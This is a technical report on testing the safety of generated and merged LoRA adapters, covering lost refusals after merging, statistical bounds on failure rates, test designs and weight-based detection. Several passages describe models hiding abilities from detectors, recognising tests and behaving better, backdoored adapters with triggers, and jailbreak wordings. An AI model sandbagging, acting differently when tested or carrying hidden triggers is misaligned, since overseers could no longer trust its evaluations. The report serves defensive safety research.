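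The company could try this on a generated adapter with almost no effort. The skill adapters in *LatentSkill* also worked slightly better on unseen tasks at half strength, so weakening an adapter does not necessarily make it less useful. The same experiments are somewhat reassuring about Gemma-2-2B, the main base model for Doc-to-LoRA. Ordinary fine-tuning on four tasks raised its harmful-response rate on HEx-PHI from zero to between 0.1 and 5.8 per cent, while LLaMA-3-8B's rose to between 3.5 and 38.9 per cent.

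Turning down the whole adapter also weakens layers that did no harm. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) changes only the layers where the adapter's update has moved away from safe behaviour. It identifies them using the difference between each layer's weights before and after the model's safety training, then blends each one with the same layer of an adapter trained on safety examples.

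Djuhera and colleagues tested this merge on Llama-3.1-8B after training on mathematics problems. Harmful responses on the DirectHarm test fell from 28.3 to 8.8 per cent, below the original model's 11.3 per cent, and mathematics accuracy went from 78.2 to 78.5 per cent. When they chose which layers to merge by the size of the change instead of its direction, mathematics accuracy dropped to 42.1 per cent and harmful responses fell only to 17.4 per cent. One safety adapter can serve every task built on the same base model, which would suit a generator, but they tested only adapters trained in the ordinary way.

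*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) argues that blending an instruction-trained model with its version before instruction training can't produce a model less safe than the worse of the two. The paper reports safety scores for two models, each blended in a range of proportions. On ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, the scores fell as the share of the earlier version grew, then levelled off near that version's own score. These results fit the claim, but they don't rule out that a blend could be less safe than both of its parts for other models or requests.

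### Low average loss and lost refusals

Researchers often predict whether two models will merge well by measuring the loss barrier, which is the highest loss on the line between the two models minus the average loss at its ends. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) trained LoRA adapters for mathematics, programming, instruction following, multilingual tasks and safety. The average barrier between pairs stayed below 0.35, even after five times the ideal amount of training. They concluded that the low rank keeps the adapters close enough for merging to work.

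They also merged all five adapters and measured how often the model refused harmful requests from HarmBench. The table shows each method's best refusal rate across eight training lengths.

| Merging method | 0.8B model (%) | 2B model (%) | 4B model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 8.5 | 12.5 | 25.5 |
| Greedy selection of adapters by validation score | 9.0 | 12.5 | 23.0 |
| Sum multiplied by a chosen strength | 10.0 | 30.5 | 50.0 |
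| TIES, which drops small changes and resolves conflicts of sign | 24.0 | 36.0 | 68.5 |
| TIES after dropping changes at random | 23.5 | 45.5 | 61.5 |

With a simple average, even the largest model failed to refuse about three quarters of the requests. Averaging five adapters leaves the safety adapter with only a fifth of its original strength. This is consistent with the low barriers, which apply to pairs of adapters. Greedy selection can leave out the safety adapter if including it lowers the accuracy score.

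A low barrier would be weak evidence about refusal even for a single pair, because the loss is an average over many tokens. Suppose a model starts a refusal with probability 0.98, and blending reduces this to 0.01. The loss on that first token rises by ln(0.98/0.01), or about 4.6. Researchers measure the loss on each token given the correct preceding text, so the model may predict the rest of the refusal as well as before. In that case, the average loss over a 100-token refusal rises by only 0.046. If one test response in five is a refusal and all are about the same length, the overall loss rises by about 0.009. A model could therefore lose nearly all its refusals while its average loss rose by far less than 0.35.

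A single safety score can hide a similar problem. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking both a merged model's overall safety score and whether its safety is consistent across levels of capability.

Refusal can survive merging better than another skill does. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, fully fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B, one to refuse harmful requests and the other to grade how harmful a medical request is. The first refused 88.0 per cent of disguised harmful requests, and the second graded 77.0 per cent of medical requests correctly. They then merged the two with equal weights, using four methods. The merged models still refused 81 to 85 per cent of the disguised requests but graded at most 12.9 per cent of the medical requests correctly.

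Choudhary and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to size, because the refusal update was four to five times as large as the other update in each layer. The two updates pointed in almost unrelated directions, so opposition between them doesn't explain the loss. When the refusal model was trained on less data, which made its update smaller, it refused 77.0 per cent of the disguised requests before merging, but one merging method produced a model that refused only 29.2 per cent. This suggests a risk for the company, because merging in a customer's adapter that is much larger than the safety adapter may remove refusal even if the two updates don't conflict.

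### Mixing stored adapters for a new website

Ishmam and colleagues built WebMix, a system for agents that use websites. Its approach falls between generating an adapter and picking one from a store. The developers train one adapter for each familiar site or design. For a new site, a "scout" explores and writes a short manual. A router reads the manual and gives each stored adapter a coefficient that sets how much of it to use. The coefficients are never negative and always total 1.

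The researchers compared WebMix with a generator built like Text-to-LoRA, using Qwen-3.5 4B and a test called TimeWarp. They held out each of TimeWarp's three kinds of site in turn: an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop.

| Method | Tasks completed on the held-out sites (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model | 22.9 |
| Generator trained to copy stored adapters | 16.3 |
| Generator trained through the task loss | 25.4 |
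| Mixture of stored adapters, without the scout | 29.2 |
| Mixture of stored adapters, with the scout | 33.8 |
| Adapter trained on the target site | 33.8 |

Mixing stored adapters beat generating every weight by 3.8 points, and adding the scout gained another 4.6. The scout's manual includes the steps for one task on the new site, so some of the second gain may come from those steps. The comparison also favors mixing, because the generator had only three kinds of site to learn from. Text-to-LoRA used 479 training tasks, and a generator trained on that much variety might do better than a mixture.

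Mixing has an advantage for a safety team because the combined update can never be larger than the largest stored adapter. But a small update can still disrupt refusal, and testing every stored adapter doesn't test the blends between them. Ishmam and colleagues measured only task success.

Their training method may be more useful for safety than the size limit. While each adapter learns its own site, a penalty discourages it from changing the base model's predictions on other sites. Removing the penalty lowered average success by more than seven points. The penalty addresses the problem Derehag found in Doc-to-LoRA, where adapters interfere with requests unrelated to their documents. Developers could add harmful requests to the examples the penalty covers, so that each adapter learns to preserve the base model's refusals. This should also reduce the damage that accumulates when several adapters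 are combined.

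## What a sample of tested contexts can prove

However the company makes and combines its adapters, it will release far more models than it tests. Suppose a model fails if its harmful-response rate h(c) is above 2 per cent, and none of 300 randomly chosen customers' models fails. The safety team might want to make any of three claims:

- The average context is safe: 𝔼_c h(c) ≤ 2%.
- Nearly all contexts are safe: P_c( h(c) > 2% ) ≤ 1%.
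- Every context is safe: h(c) ≤ 2% for all c.

A random sample can support the claims about the average and about nearly all contexts. It can refute the claim about every context with one failure, but it can't prove that claim while any context remains untested.

A low average can hide very bad models. If one model in 100 answers every harmful request and the other 99 refuse them all, the average is 1 per cent. But the average does limit how common failures can be. If it is 0.1 per cent, at most 5 per cent of contexts can produce models that answer more than 2 per cent of harmful requests, because a larger share would by itself push the average above 0.1 per cent.

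The average also depends on how much weight each customer gets. *Fast Rate Bounds for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning with Different Sample Sizes* (Zakerinia and Lampert, 2025) distinguishes between weighting all customers equally and weighting them by how much data they have. Equal weights suit a provider that wants to serve every customer well, while weighting by data suits one that wants to make as few mistakes as possible overall. With weighting by data, however, a florist with ten messages a day hardly affects the average compared with a bank that has a million.

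### The rule of three

If a share q of all customers' models fail, a randomly chosen model passes with probability 1 − q, and 300 of them all pass with probability (1 − q)³⁰⁰. At q = 1 per cent, this is about 4.9 per cent. If more than 1 per cent of models failed, a clean result would be even less likely, so the team can rule that out with 95 per cent confidence. For n tests, the limit solves

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

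because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The confidence level describes the method: over many repetitions, it gives a limit below the true share at most 5 per cent of the time.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided version, the Clopper–Pearson interval. It splits the 5 per cent between an upper and a lower limit, which raises the upper limit here to 1.2 per cent. The interval also works when some tests fail. If one of the 300 models fails, the one-sided limit rises from 1.0 to about 1.6 per cent.

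A limit of 1 per cent still allows 500 failing models among the company's 50,000 customers, or 10,000 among a million users. To lower the limit to 100 in a million, the team would need about 30,000 tests without a failure.

Drug safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is. The 1 per cent is also an upper limit, and the true share may be zero. The rule gives a much weaker limit for subgroups, because each contains fewer tested customers. If 30 of the 300 tested customers work in Polish, the limit for that group is nearly 10 per cent.

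The customers must be a random sample, and the team can't keep reusing them. If the team repairs the generator after a failure and retests the same 300 customers, a clean result no longer supports the limit, because the repair may have helped only those customers.

### Failures that a test misses

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm in a trial before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. The rule of three assumes that a test always detects a failing model, but a test with a limited number of requests will sometimes miss one.

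Suppose the team sends each model 100 harmful requests, drawn at random from a much larger collection, and passes it if no answer is harmful. A model that would answer 1 per cent of the whole collection harmfully passes with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. If the team now counts any model with a rate of at least 1 per cent as a failure, each test catches a failing model at least 63 per cent of the time. The limit on the share of failing models then solves

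(1 − 0.63q)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives about 1.6 per cent instead of 1.0.

This test uses 30,000 requests in all. Sending 10 requests to each of 3,000 models would use the same number and lower the limit to about 1.0 per cent. Generating an adapter takes less than a second, so the larger sample adds little time. However, the team learns less about each model.

The calculation requires a new random set of requests for each model. If every model gets the same 100 requests, and those requests leave out a kind that the generator's adapters handle badly, all 300 tests will miss the problem.

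A test with no harmful answers at all is also unlikely. If every model answers 0.1 per cent of harmful requests harmfully, 30,000 requests will produce about 30 harmful answers. The team could pass any model that gives at most two harmful answers to 100 requests, but a model that answers 5 per cent of them harmfully on average would then pass 12 per cent of the time.

An automatic judge makes mistakes too. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) gives guarantees on the error rates of such judges, but each guarantee holds only for one distribution of prompts and one model writing the responses. A model with a generated adapter may write differently, so the team would have to check the judge on that model's responses.

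### When use differs from testing

The tested customers may also differ from the ones the company later serves. Let p(c) be the probability of context c in the test and u(c) its probability in use. If no context is more than w times as common in use as in the test, then u(c) ≤ w·p(c), and adding this up over the failing contexts gives

share that fail in use ≤ w × share that fail in the test distribution

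For example, clinics might make up 2 per cent of customers in the test distribution and 10 per cent in actual use. If no other group's share grows by a larger factor, w is 5 and the limit rises from 1 to 5 per cent. This is the worst case, in which the failures are concentrated in the groups that grew most.

If the test distribution included no hospitals, no value of w is large enough, so the test puts no bound on the failure rate for hospitals. All of their models could fail. If hospitals make up 8 per cent of use, the limit on the overall failure rate is therefore 8 per cent plus w times 1 per cent.

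The team can do better if it knows how much more common each kind of context has become, because it can then weight each test result by u(c)/p(c), so that results for clinics count five times as much. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) uses such weights to keep a system's average loss below a chosen limit. Its guarantee assumes that the weights are known and that every context found in use could also have appeared in the test. *Prompt Risk Control* (2023) addresses the case where developers have new users' queries but no scores for the responses. The company would be in a similar position, because it has its new customers' pages before it runs any safety tests.

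In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) wanted to certify that a system that may decline to answer will answer at least a given share of the new traffic, and that at most a given share of those answers will be wrong. They proved that a method that uses only an upper limit on the weights can't certify some systems that meet both conditions, however much data it has.

The method certified 583 of 1,024 simulated settings when it had the exact weights, but only 8 when it had to estimate them. It never certified a system that violated its guarantees. On a real shift, from questions about Wikipedia to questions about news, it certified nothing.

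The company could make two similar promises, for example that at least 90 per cent of new customers will get a generated adapter and that at most 1 per cent of those adapters will fail. The other customers would get the base model alone.

### What meta-learning theory can add

Training a generator is an example of meta-learning, which means learning from many tasks in a way that helps with new ones. Theorists have asked how well results on the training tasks predict results on new ones. Most assume, as Jonathan Baxter did in 2000, that past and future tasks are drawn independently from the same distribution.

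Amit and Meir (2017), in *Meta-Learning by Adjusting Priors Based on Extended PAC-Bayes Theory*, study a learner that uses n tasks to find a good "prior", which is a probability distribution over models that serves as a starting point for each new task. With probability at least 1 − δ,

loss on new tasks ≤ loss on training tasks + (1/n) Σᵢ √[ (D + Dᵢ + ln(2n·mᵢ/δ)) / (2(mᵢ − 1)) ] + √[ (D + ln(2n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)) ]

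Both losses are averages over tasks, and mᵢ is the number of examples for task i. D measures how far the learner's choice of priors moved from the choice fixed before it saw any data, and Dᵢ measures how far the models for task i moved from the prior. The middle term accounts for the limited number of examples per task, and the last for the limited number of tasks.

Besides Baxter's assumption, the bound requires independent examples within each task, a loss between 0 and 1, and the same learning procedure for every task. It limits only the average loss across tasks, so the loss on some new tasks can still be high. If the training tasks contain no harmful requests, neither the bound nor the training loss provides any information about refusal.

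Even if D is zero, the last term for 300 tasks at 95 per cent confidence is 12.5 percentage points. The rule of three gives 1 per cent for the same number of contexts, partly because it uses contexts held out of training. Because of the square root, halving the last term takes roughly four times as many tasks. Zakerinia and Lampert prove bounds that can shrink in inverse proportion to the number of training examples when the training error is close to zero, much as 3/n does with the number of tests.

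The theory runs into the same trouble as sampling when new tasks come from a different distribution. *Bridging the Gap Between Practice and PAC-Bayes Theory in Few-Shot Meta-Learning* (2021) handles this by adding a penalty to the bound:

(1/λ) ln 𝔼_P exp( λ[ R(P, T) − R(P, T̃) ] )

R(P, T) and R(P, T̃) are the average losses with prior P on the new and old distributions of tasks, and λ is a positive number that the analyst chooses. To calculate the penalty, the team would need to know how much worse its models do on new customers, which is what it was trying to find out.

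*Generalization Bounds via Meta-Learned Model Representations* (Leblanc, Bazinet et al., 2024) instead certifies each generated network separately. Its hypernetwork compresses a new task's examples into a short code and generates a small classifier from that code. A shorter or simpler code gives a tighter upper bound on the classifier's error.

This worked well when the tasks differed greatly, such as telling different pairs of digits or objects apart. Most versions of the new method gave useful limits on those tasks, which earlier methods had failed to do. When the tasks were similar, the hypernetwork did about as well as one that ignored its input. The method needs labelled examples from every new task. To get them, the company would have to send harmful requests to each customer's own model and judge the answers.

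### Eight tests for twenty policies

When contexts are combinations of known parts, a team can choose its tests instead of drawing them at random. Suppose customers can switch each of 20 safety policies on or off. That allows 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets, but eight tests can cover all four settings of every pair of policies: both on, both off, only the first on, and only the second on.

*Structures and lower bounds for binary covering arrays* (Choi, Kim and Oh, 2011) describes a construction in which every policy is on in the first test. Each policy is also on in three of the other seven tests, and no two policies are on in the same three. The table shows this for four policies.

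| Policy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | on | on | on | on | off | off | off | off |
| Privacy | on | on | on | off | on | off | off | off |
| Misinformation | on | off | off | on | on | on | off | off |
| Sexual content | on | off | off | off | off | on | on | on |

Suppose there are eight tests, and each policy is on in test 1 and in a different set of three of the other seven. Any two policies are then both on in test 1. Because their sets of three differ, each policy is on in at least one test where the other is off. Together the two sets include at most six of the last seven tests, so both policies are off in at least one. There are 35 ways to choose three tests from seven, so eight tests are enough to cover every on/off combination for each pair among up to 35 policies. Seven tests are enough for only 15.

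The eight tests can miss a failure that depends on three policies, such as one that occurs only when privacy is on and violence and self-harm are both off. A result that Choi and colleagues cite implies that 18 tests can cover all eight on/off combinations of any three of the 20 policies.

With a budget of 300 tests, the team hardly needs a special design. If it switches each policy on or off by a coin toss, the 300 random subsets will almost certainly include all 16 on/off combinations for every group of four policies. Carefully chosen subsets are most useful when each test is expensive, for example when people have to judge the answers.

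Such designs come from software testing, where they have a good record. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that one or two factors cause most software failures and that it has never seen a failure that took more than six. It adds that testing all combinations of t factors is close to exhaustive only if no fault depends on more than t of them.

Neural networks may not meet that condition, because many small effects can add up. Suppose the model's refusal margin on a harmful request is 1.0 with all policies on, and turning off any policy lowers it by 0.06, even a policy about something else. The margin stays positive until 17 policies are off. In a balanced version of the eight-test design, no test has more than 12 off, so the model would pass all eight. Only 1,351 of the 1,048,576 subsets have 17 or more policies off, and a random sample of 300 subsets would include none of them about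 two times in three. A single test with every policy off would reveal the problem.

Compliance2LoRA's test of switched-off pairs covered only three of its eight policies. Eight policies have 256 subsets, so a team could test them all instead of inferring results for untested ones.

### Using smoothness to cover the gaps

One assumption that would link untested contexts to tested ones is that h changes only gradually:

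h(c) ≤ h(c′) + L·d(c, c′)

Here c′ is a tested context, d is a measure of distance and L, the Lipschitz constant, is the fastest rate at which h can change with distance. Suppose h(c′) is 0.5 per cent, L is 3 percentage points per unit of distance, and a new customer is 0.3 units from c′. The new customer's rate is then at most 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 per cent, below the company's limit of 2 per cent. If every possible customer were this close to a tested one with a similar rate, the team could claim that every context is safe.

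The difficulty is finding L. If two tested contexts are 0.2 units apart and have rates of 0.5 and 1.1 per cent, L must be at least 3. But a context halfway between them could have a rate of 40 per cent, and L would then be at least 395. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (Keslin, 2026) explains that testing some contexts can't give an upper limit on L, because L is a maximum over all contexts. The tests can give a lower limit, and Keslin proves that this limit approaches L as the number of randomly placed tests grows. A safety claim needs an upper limit, which would have to come from a mathematical analysis of the generator and the base model.

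*Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) notes that L becomes harder to estimate as the number of dimensions grows. Getting close to every context also becomes harder. With 20 policies that can each be on or off, a natural distance between two subsets is the number of policies that are on in one and off in the other. However the team chooses its 300 tests, at least 61 per cent of all subsets will differ from every tested one by four or more policies.

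A useful L may not even exist. If the team uses a fixed list of 200 requests and the models answer without randomness, h can change only in jumps of at least half a percentage point, and the contexts on either side of a jump may be almost identical. Text embeddings make this worse, because they can place opposite rules close together.

### Certifying answers to a distribution of prompts

Even for one model and one request, a test usually sees only a few of the possible answers. Nazeri and colleagues give an example in which repeated sampling found no harmful answers to a prompt at one randomness setting but four at a higher one. They therefore search the tree of possible answers for harmful ones and add up their probabilities. The total is a guaranteed lower limit on the chance of a harmful answer, so it can prove that a model is unsafe but can't prove that it is safe.

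*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates lower and upper limits on the probability of an acceptable answer. It repeatedly takes the most probable unfinished answer and extends it by every possible next token. An automatic check classifies each finished answer as acceptable or not. If the acceptable answers found so far have a total probability of 0.70 and the unacceptable ones 0.05, the chance of an acceptable answer is between 0.70 and 0.95. This range narrows as the search continues.

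Wadhwa and colleagues extended this to a distribution of prompts by drawing 300 at random, each combining a request with instructions designed to provoke a bad answer. They called a prompt risky if the chance of an unacceptable answer was above 10 per cent, then used the number of risky prompts to calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of risky prompts in the whole distribution. In a test for leaked email addresses, that share was at least 42 per cent for each of five models, at 95 per cent confidence.

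The method was better at proving risk than safety. In a test of insecure code, it found 103 prompts risky and 54 safe for Qwen3-4B, and left 143 undecided. A team that wanted an upper limit on risk would have to count the undecided prompts as risky, which would bring the risky share to 82 per cent of the sample.

The company could draw a customer and a harmful request at random, generate the customer's adapter and run BEAVER on the resulting model. If it did this 300 times and every result was safe, it could conclude that at most about 1 per cent of such pairs are risky. Using BEAVER would largely remove the error from sampling answers. The conclusion would still be about the average customer, because with one request each, the company can't tell whether the risky pairs are spread evenly or belong to a few very unsafe models.

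Averages over prompts can hide similar differences. *Lumos* (2025) reports lower and upper limits on the share of safe answers that Qwen3-4B gives to ten prompts, each combined with 50 random jailbreaks (wordings meant to get past refusals). The share was at least 75 per cent for six prompts and at most 21 per cent for three. The limits average 52 and 76 per cent, a range that describes neither group well.

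BEAVER's guarantee holds only for the weights it examined, so each adapter needs its own run. Wadhwa and colleagues checked 300 prompts for one model in under 25 minutes. At that speed, checking 100 requests for each of 300 customers would take about 42 hours, if switching adapters didn't slow it down. They also limited answers to 16 or 32 tokens, because longer answers make the search much larger. That is often enough to show whether an answer begins with a refusal, but a model can begin by refusing and then give harmful instructions.

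## Test designs and checks on each generated adapter

Testing on a random sample of current customers shows little about how the generator will handle a new kind of customer. To find out, the safety team has to exclude some kinds of customer from the generator's training and test on them afterwards. The team can also check each adapter before its first use.

### Withholding whole categories

Withholding every florist is a harder and more informative test than withholding random customers. Random withholding is not enough, because a withheld florist will resemble hundreds of florists in the training data.

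Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, used a split of this kind to test whether models can report how fine-tuning changed their safety. They collected 213 public adapters and sorted 1,523 harmful requests into 13 categories. They trained on most of the adapters and nine of the categories, then tested on new adapters, new categories, and both at once. They kept all adapters from one uploader on the same side of the split because they may be closely related. The company should treat franchises the same way, since their pages may be nearly identical.

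A test programme for a generator could follow these steps:

1. Withhold whole industries, and whole kinds of harmful request if the generator's training includes any.
2. Withhold some combinations of familiar elements, such as Polish-language pharmacies. Pathmanathan and Huang did this with pairs of policies.
3. Train the generator on the rest.
4. Measure how far each test page is from the nearest training page, and group the pages by distance.
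5. Add pages outside the training range, such as handbooks longer than any in training.
6. Send every adapted model both harmful and harmless requests.
7. Send the same requests to the base model with the page in its prompt, and to the base model alone.

If the harmful-response rate rises with distance, the company can set a distance beyond which it won't use a generated adapter. If the rate doesn't rise, that measure of distance is a poor guide to safety, and the team should try another.

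A test needs enough examples of each kind of harmful request. Yoshida and colleagues had 327 requests about violence but only 20 about political persuasion. A model that answers 10 per cent of such requests harmfully has about a 12 per cent chance of giving no harmful answers to 20 of them.

The harmless requests reveal models that refuse too much and models that no longer work. An automatic judge can mistake a broken model for a dangerous one. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) reports this error with adapters that made a model repeat meaningless tokens. The judge Llama Guard classified 99.4 per cent of the responses as unsafe, but GPT-4o classified none of the 300 it checked as harmful.

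### An example with numbers

Suppose the company's customers come from 40 industries, and the team withholds five. It then tests 300 customers in five groups.

| Group | Customers | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Near | 60 | The customer, whose page is close to a training page |
| Far | 60 | The customer, whose page is far from any training page |
| Recombined | 60 | The combination of a familiar industry and a familiar language |
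| Withheld | 60 | The industry, with 12 customers from each of the five |
| Out of range | 60 | The length of the page |

For each of 300 customers, the team draws 100 harmful and 50 harmless requests and sends each request to the model three times, once with the adapter, once with the page in the prompt, and once with neither. That makes 300 × 150 × 3 = 135,000 answers. A judge model reads each answer, which brings the total to 270,000 model calls. At a tenth of a cent per call, the test costs $270.

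Comparing the three versions helps the team find the cause of a problem. Suppose that, in the withheld industries, the base model gives harmful answers to 2 per cent of harmful requests, the model with the page in its prompt to 3 per cent, and the model with the adapter to 8 per cent. The page's content then seems to account for one percentage point of the increase and the adapter for five. If the rate were also 8 per cent with the page in the prompt, the page would be the likely problem, and a better generator might not help.

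The 60 customers from withheld industries represent only five industries, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Even if the team chose the five industries at random and all of them passed, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the share of new industries that would fail is about 45 per cent. To lower that limit, the team could divide the 40 industries into five sets of eight and train five generators, each with a different set withheld. If all 40 industries passed when withheld, the limit would fall to about 7 per cent.

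That would take a lot of compute. Training Doc-to-LoRA took five days on eight high-end GPUs. At that rate, the five generators would take 25 days to train, and the final generator, trained on every industry, would take another five. The result would also measure the training method rather than the final generator.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use, which weakens any result based on its behaviour. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) cites evidence that models with downloadable weights recognise tests more as they get larger.

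### Searching for the worst context

If one customer page in 10,000 produces a dangerous model, a random sample of 300 pages will probably include no such page. A search has a better chance of finding one because it uses earlier results to decide what to test next. The team starts with varied pages, keeps those whose models give the most harmful answers, makes small changes to them and tests the new versions. With 50 rounds of 100 pages and 20 requests per page, the team generates 5,000 adapters and 100,000 answers. The search can also track the probability of a refusal, which may show that the models are getting worse before one gives a harmful answer.

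The team should retest the worst pages with new requests, because some will look bad by chance. If all 5,000 models had a true harmful-response rate of 2 per cent, about three of them would still answer at least four of their 20 requests harmfully.

A confirmed failure proves that the generator can produce an unsafe model, although it doesn't show how common such models are. A search that finds no failures proves much less, because the team did not choose the pages at random and so can't calculate an upper limit on the share of failures. The worst page may also be unlike anything the search tried.

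Past searches have missed problems that a later method detected. In one exercise by the UK AI Security Institute, a team trained models to hide some of their abilities, and ten detection methods failed to identify them reliably. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, later trained an adapter that makes a model describe behaviour it has learned. This adapter gave a useful but far from reliable signal. With it attached, the models reported hiding abilities in 33.0 per cent of responses, compared with 15.8 per cent for other misbehaving models that were not hiding abilities.

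The team can check how well its search detects failures by planting one. It could train a copy of the generator to produce unsafe adapters for one narrow kind of page, then run the search without using any information about which kind. If the search misses several failures planted this way, finding nothing in the real generator is weak evidence that the generator is safe.

### Checking the base model and the size of the update

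An adapter works properly only with the base model for which it was made. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, a paper at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, checked two things about public adapters. The base model named in the adapter's settings had to match the intended one exactly, and the update had to be large enough to have an effect. They measured its size as

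√( ‖B₁A₁‖² + ‖B₂A₂‖² + … )

with one term for each adapted matrix, where ‖BA‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries in BA. The result had to exceed 1.

Only 6 of 80 adapters passed. Of the 62 that loaded, 41 listed a different base model and 11 had almost no effect. These figures show what a user might get by searching a public site for a model's name and using the results without checking them. Many of the 74 adapters that failed would have worked with the base model they listed, so not all of them were defective.

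One adapter's public page listed it for Llama 3.1, but its settings specified Llama 3. When Aharon and colleagues added it to a merge of four sound adapters, accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 61.5 to 38.1 per cent. They also compared the next-token predictions of the adapted and unadapted models on ten short prompts, but this test did not expose the mistake because the faulty adapter changed the predictions by an amount within the range of the sound ones.

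For a generator, the equivalent mistake would be to update the base model and keep using the old generator. The company can prevent this by storing a digital fingerprint of the base model's files with each generator and checking before use that it matches the current base model. The check takes almost no compute, but Aharon and colleagues point out that an adapter can pass it and still be harmful.

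### Limiting size and direction

The company could also cap the size of adapters and scale down any that exceed the limit. This might prevent damage like that from Internalizer's overlong documents, if the size of the combined update was the cause. But an adapter's size is a poor test of refusal. The four sound adapters in Aharon and colleagues' merge ranged from 1.1 to 16.6, and in a pilot experiment by Paul, the adapters whose behaviour had changed most were within 4 per cent of the average size of ordinary ones.

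A limit on direction is more selective. *CSULoRA* describes a method that compares the base model's weights before and after its safety and instruction training, and finds the main directions of that change on the input and output sides of each matrix. It then splits an adapter's update into four parts: one that lies within those directions on both sides, two that do so on only one side, and one that does so on neither. The first part stays as it is. The method multiplies each of the others by

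1 / (1 + E / E_ref)

where E is the sum of the squares of that part's entries. E_ref is the same sum for the first part, plus 5 per cent of the total for all four.

If the four sums are 10, 20, 20 and 50, E_ref is 10 + 5 = 15. The method then keeps 43 per cent of each part that matches on one side and 23 per cent of the part that matches on neither.

The developers tested the method on adapters trained on 19,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful ones. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the models did not refuse. SafeLoRA is an older method that completely removes the unmatched part of selected updates.

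| Version | Llama-3.2-3B (%) | Gemma-3-4B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| With the trained adapter | 60.6 | 48.9 |
| After SafeLoRA | 62.1 | 4.0 |
| After CSULoRA | 1.7 | 1.4 |

CSULoRA lowered the Llama model's score on an instruction-following test by 3.8 points and slightly raised the Gemma model's. The refusal measure only searched for phrases such as "I can't help", so it did not check whether the other answers were harmful. SafeLoRA's failure on Llama shows that a limit on direction needs testing on each base model.

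Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, give a reason to doubt that such methods isolate safety. They trained five models on mathematics problems or on harmful answers, then kept only the part of each update that lay in the main directions of the earlier safety and instruction training. This part had a larger effect than a random part of similar size, but it strengthened both mathematical skill and harmful behaviour.

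Ponkshe and colleagues also trained on a mixture of both kinds of data and removed those directions. Mathematics accuracy fell faster than after random removal, while harmfulness fell at about the same rate. They also found that harmful and useful requests activate overlapping directions inside the model. This is a further reason not to rely on blocking changes along a few refusal directions.

Both studies can be right. CSULoRA may work partly because it weakens most of the adapter's directions, whatever they represent. The developers compared it with five other methods, but not with reducing the adapter's overall strength. A company considering CSULoRA should make that comparison first, since reducing the strength is easier.

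### Predicting behaviour from the weights

Paul asked whether a program could predict harmful behaviour from an adapter's weights without running the model. The experiment used 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Ten came from ordinary training on good answers, and 14 came from direct preference optimization with the preferences reversed, so that the model learned to prefer either harmful or unhelpful answers. Most of the others came from writing a chosen direction into the weights without training.

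For each matrix, Paul calculated the spectrum of BA, a list of numbers that measure how strongly the update acts along each of its main directions. A simple classifier used the spectra and the directions to give each adapter a "drift" score. It separated the ordinary adapters from the altered ones without error, though the test included only 11 adapters.

Across the 24 adapters from the first two groups, the drift score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the harmful-response rate, where 1 would mean that both measures put the adapters in the same order and 0 would mean no relation. Models trained to prefer harmful answers gave harmful responses to 26.6 per cent of requests on average, compared with 11.2 per cent for the ordinary models.

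The correlation is less useful than it seems because nearly all the scores were close to 0 or 1, so they mostly divided the adapters into two groups. The groups were also trained with different methods, and the classifier may have learned to recognise the method rather than the harm. It also gave high scores to the adapters trained to prefer unhelpful answers, although their average harmful-response rate was only 15.3 per cent.

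The classifier failed completely on the adapters made without training, rating every one of them as less altered than every adapter from preference training. The adapters made without training also made the model repeat meaningless tokens, so the failure may be better evidence about broken adapters than about working ones made by another method.

Two studies of backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off, also report perfectly separating backdoored adapters from clean ones using the weights alone. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* did this for three model families using the shape of the spectrum. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) used only the size of the updates, which Paul had found useless for telling the two kinds of reversed preference apart. The features that distinguish adapters therefore seem to depend on how they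 were made and what they do.

A generator makes adapters in yet another way, so a company shouldn't apply a classifier trained on ordinary adapters to generated ones. It could train its own classifier on the 300 adapters and measured harmful-response rates from its test programme. It should first train without the adapters for the withheld industries, to test whether the classifier can predict their harmful-response rates.

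### Asking the model what changed

A model can also learn to describe its own adapter. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made 4,760 small adapters, each of which caused a model to talk about one hidden topic, but only after a trigger such as a particular code number. They then trained one more adapter on 4,660 of these. A model with both this adapter and a hidden-topic adapter attached could answer "What topic were you trained on?"

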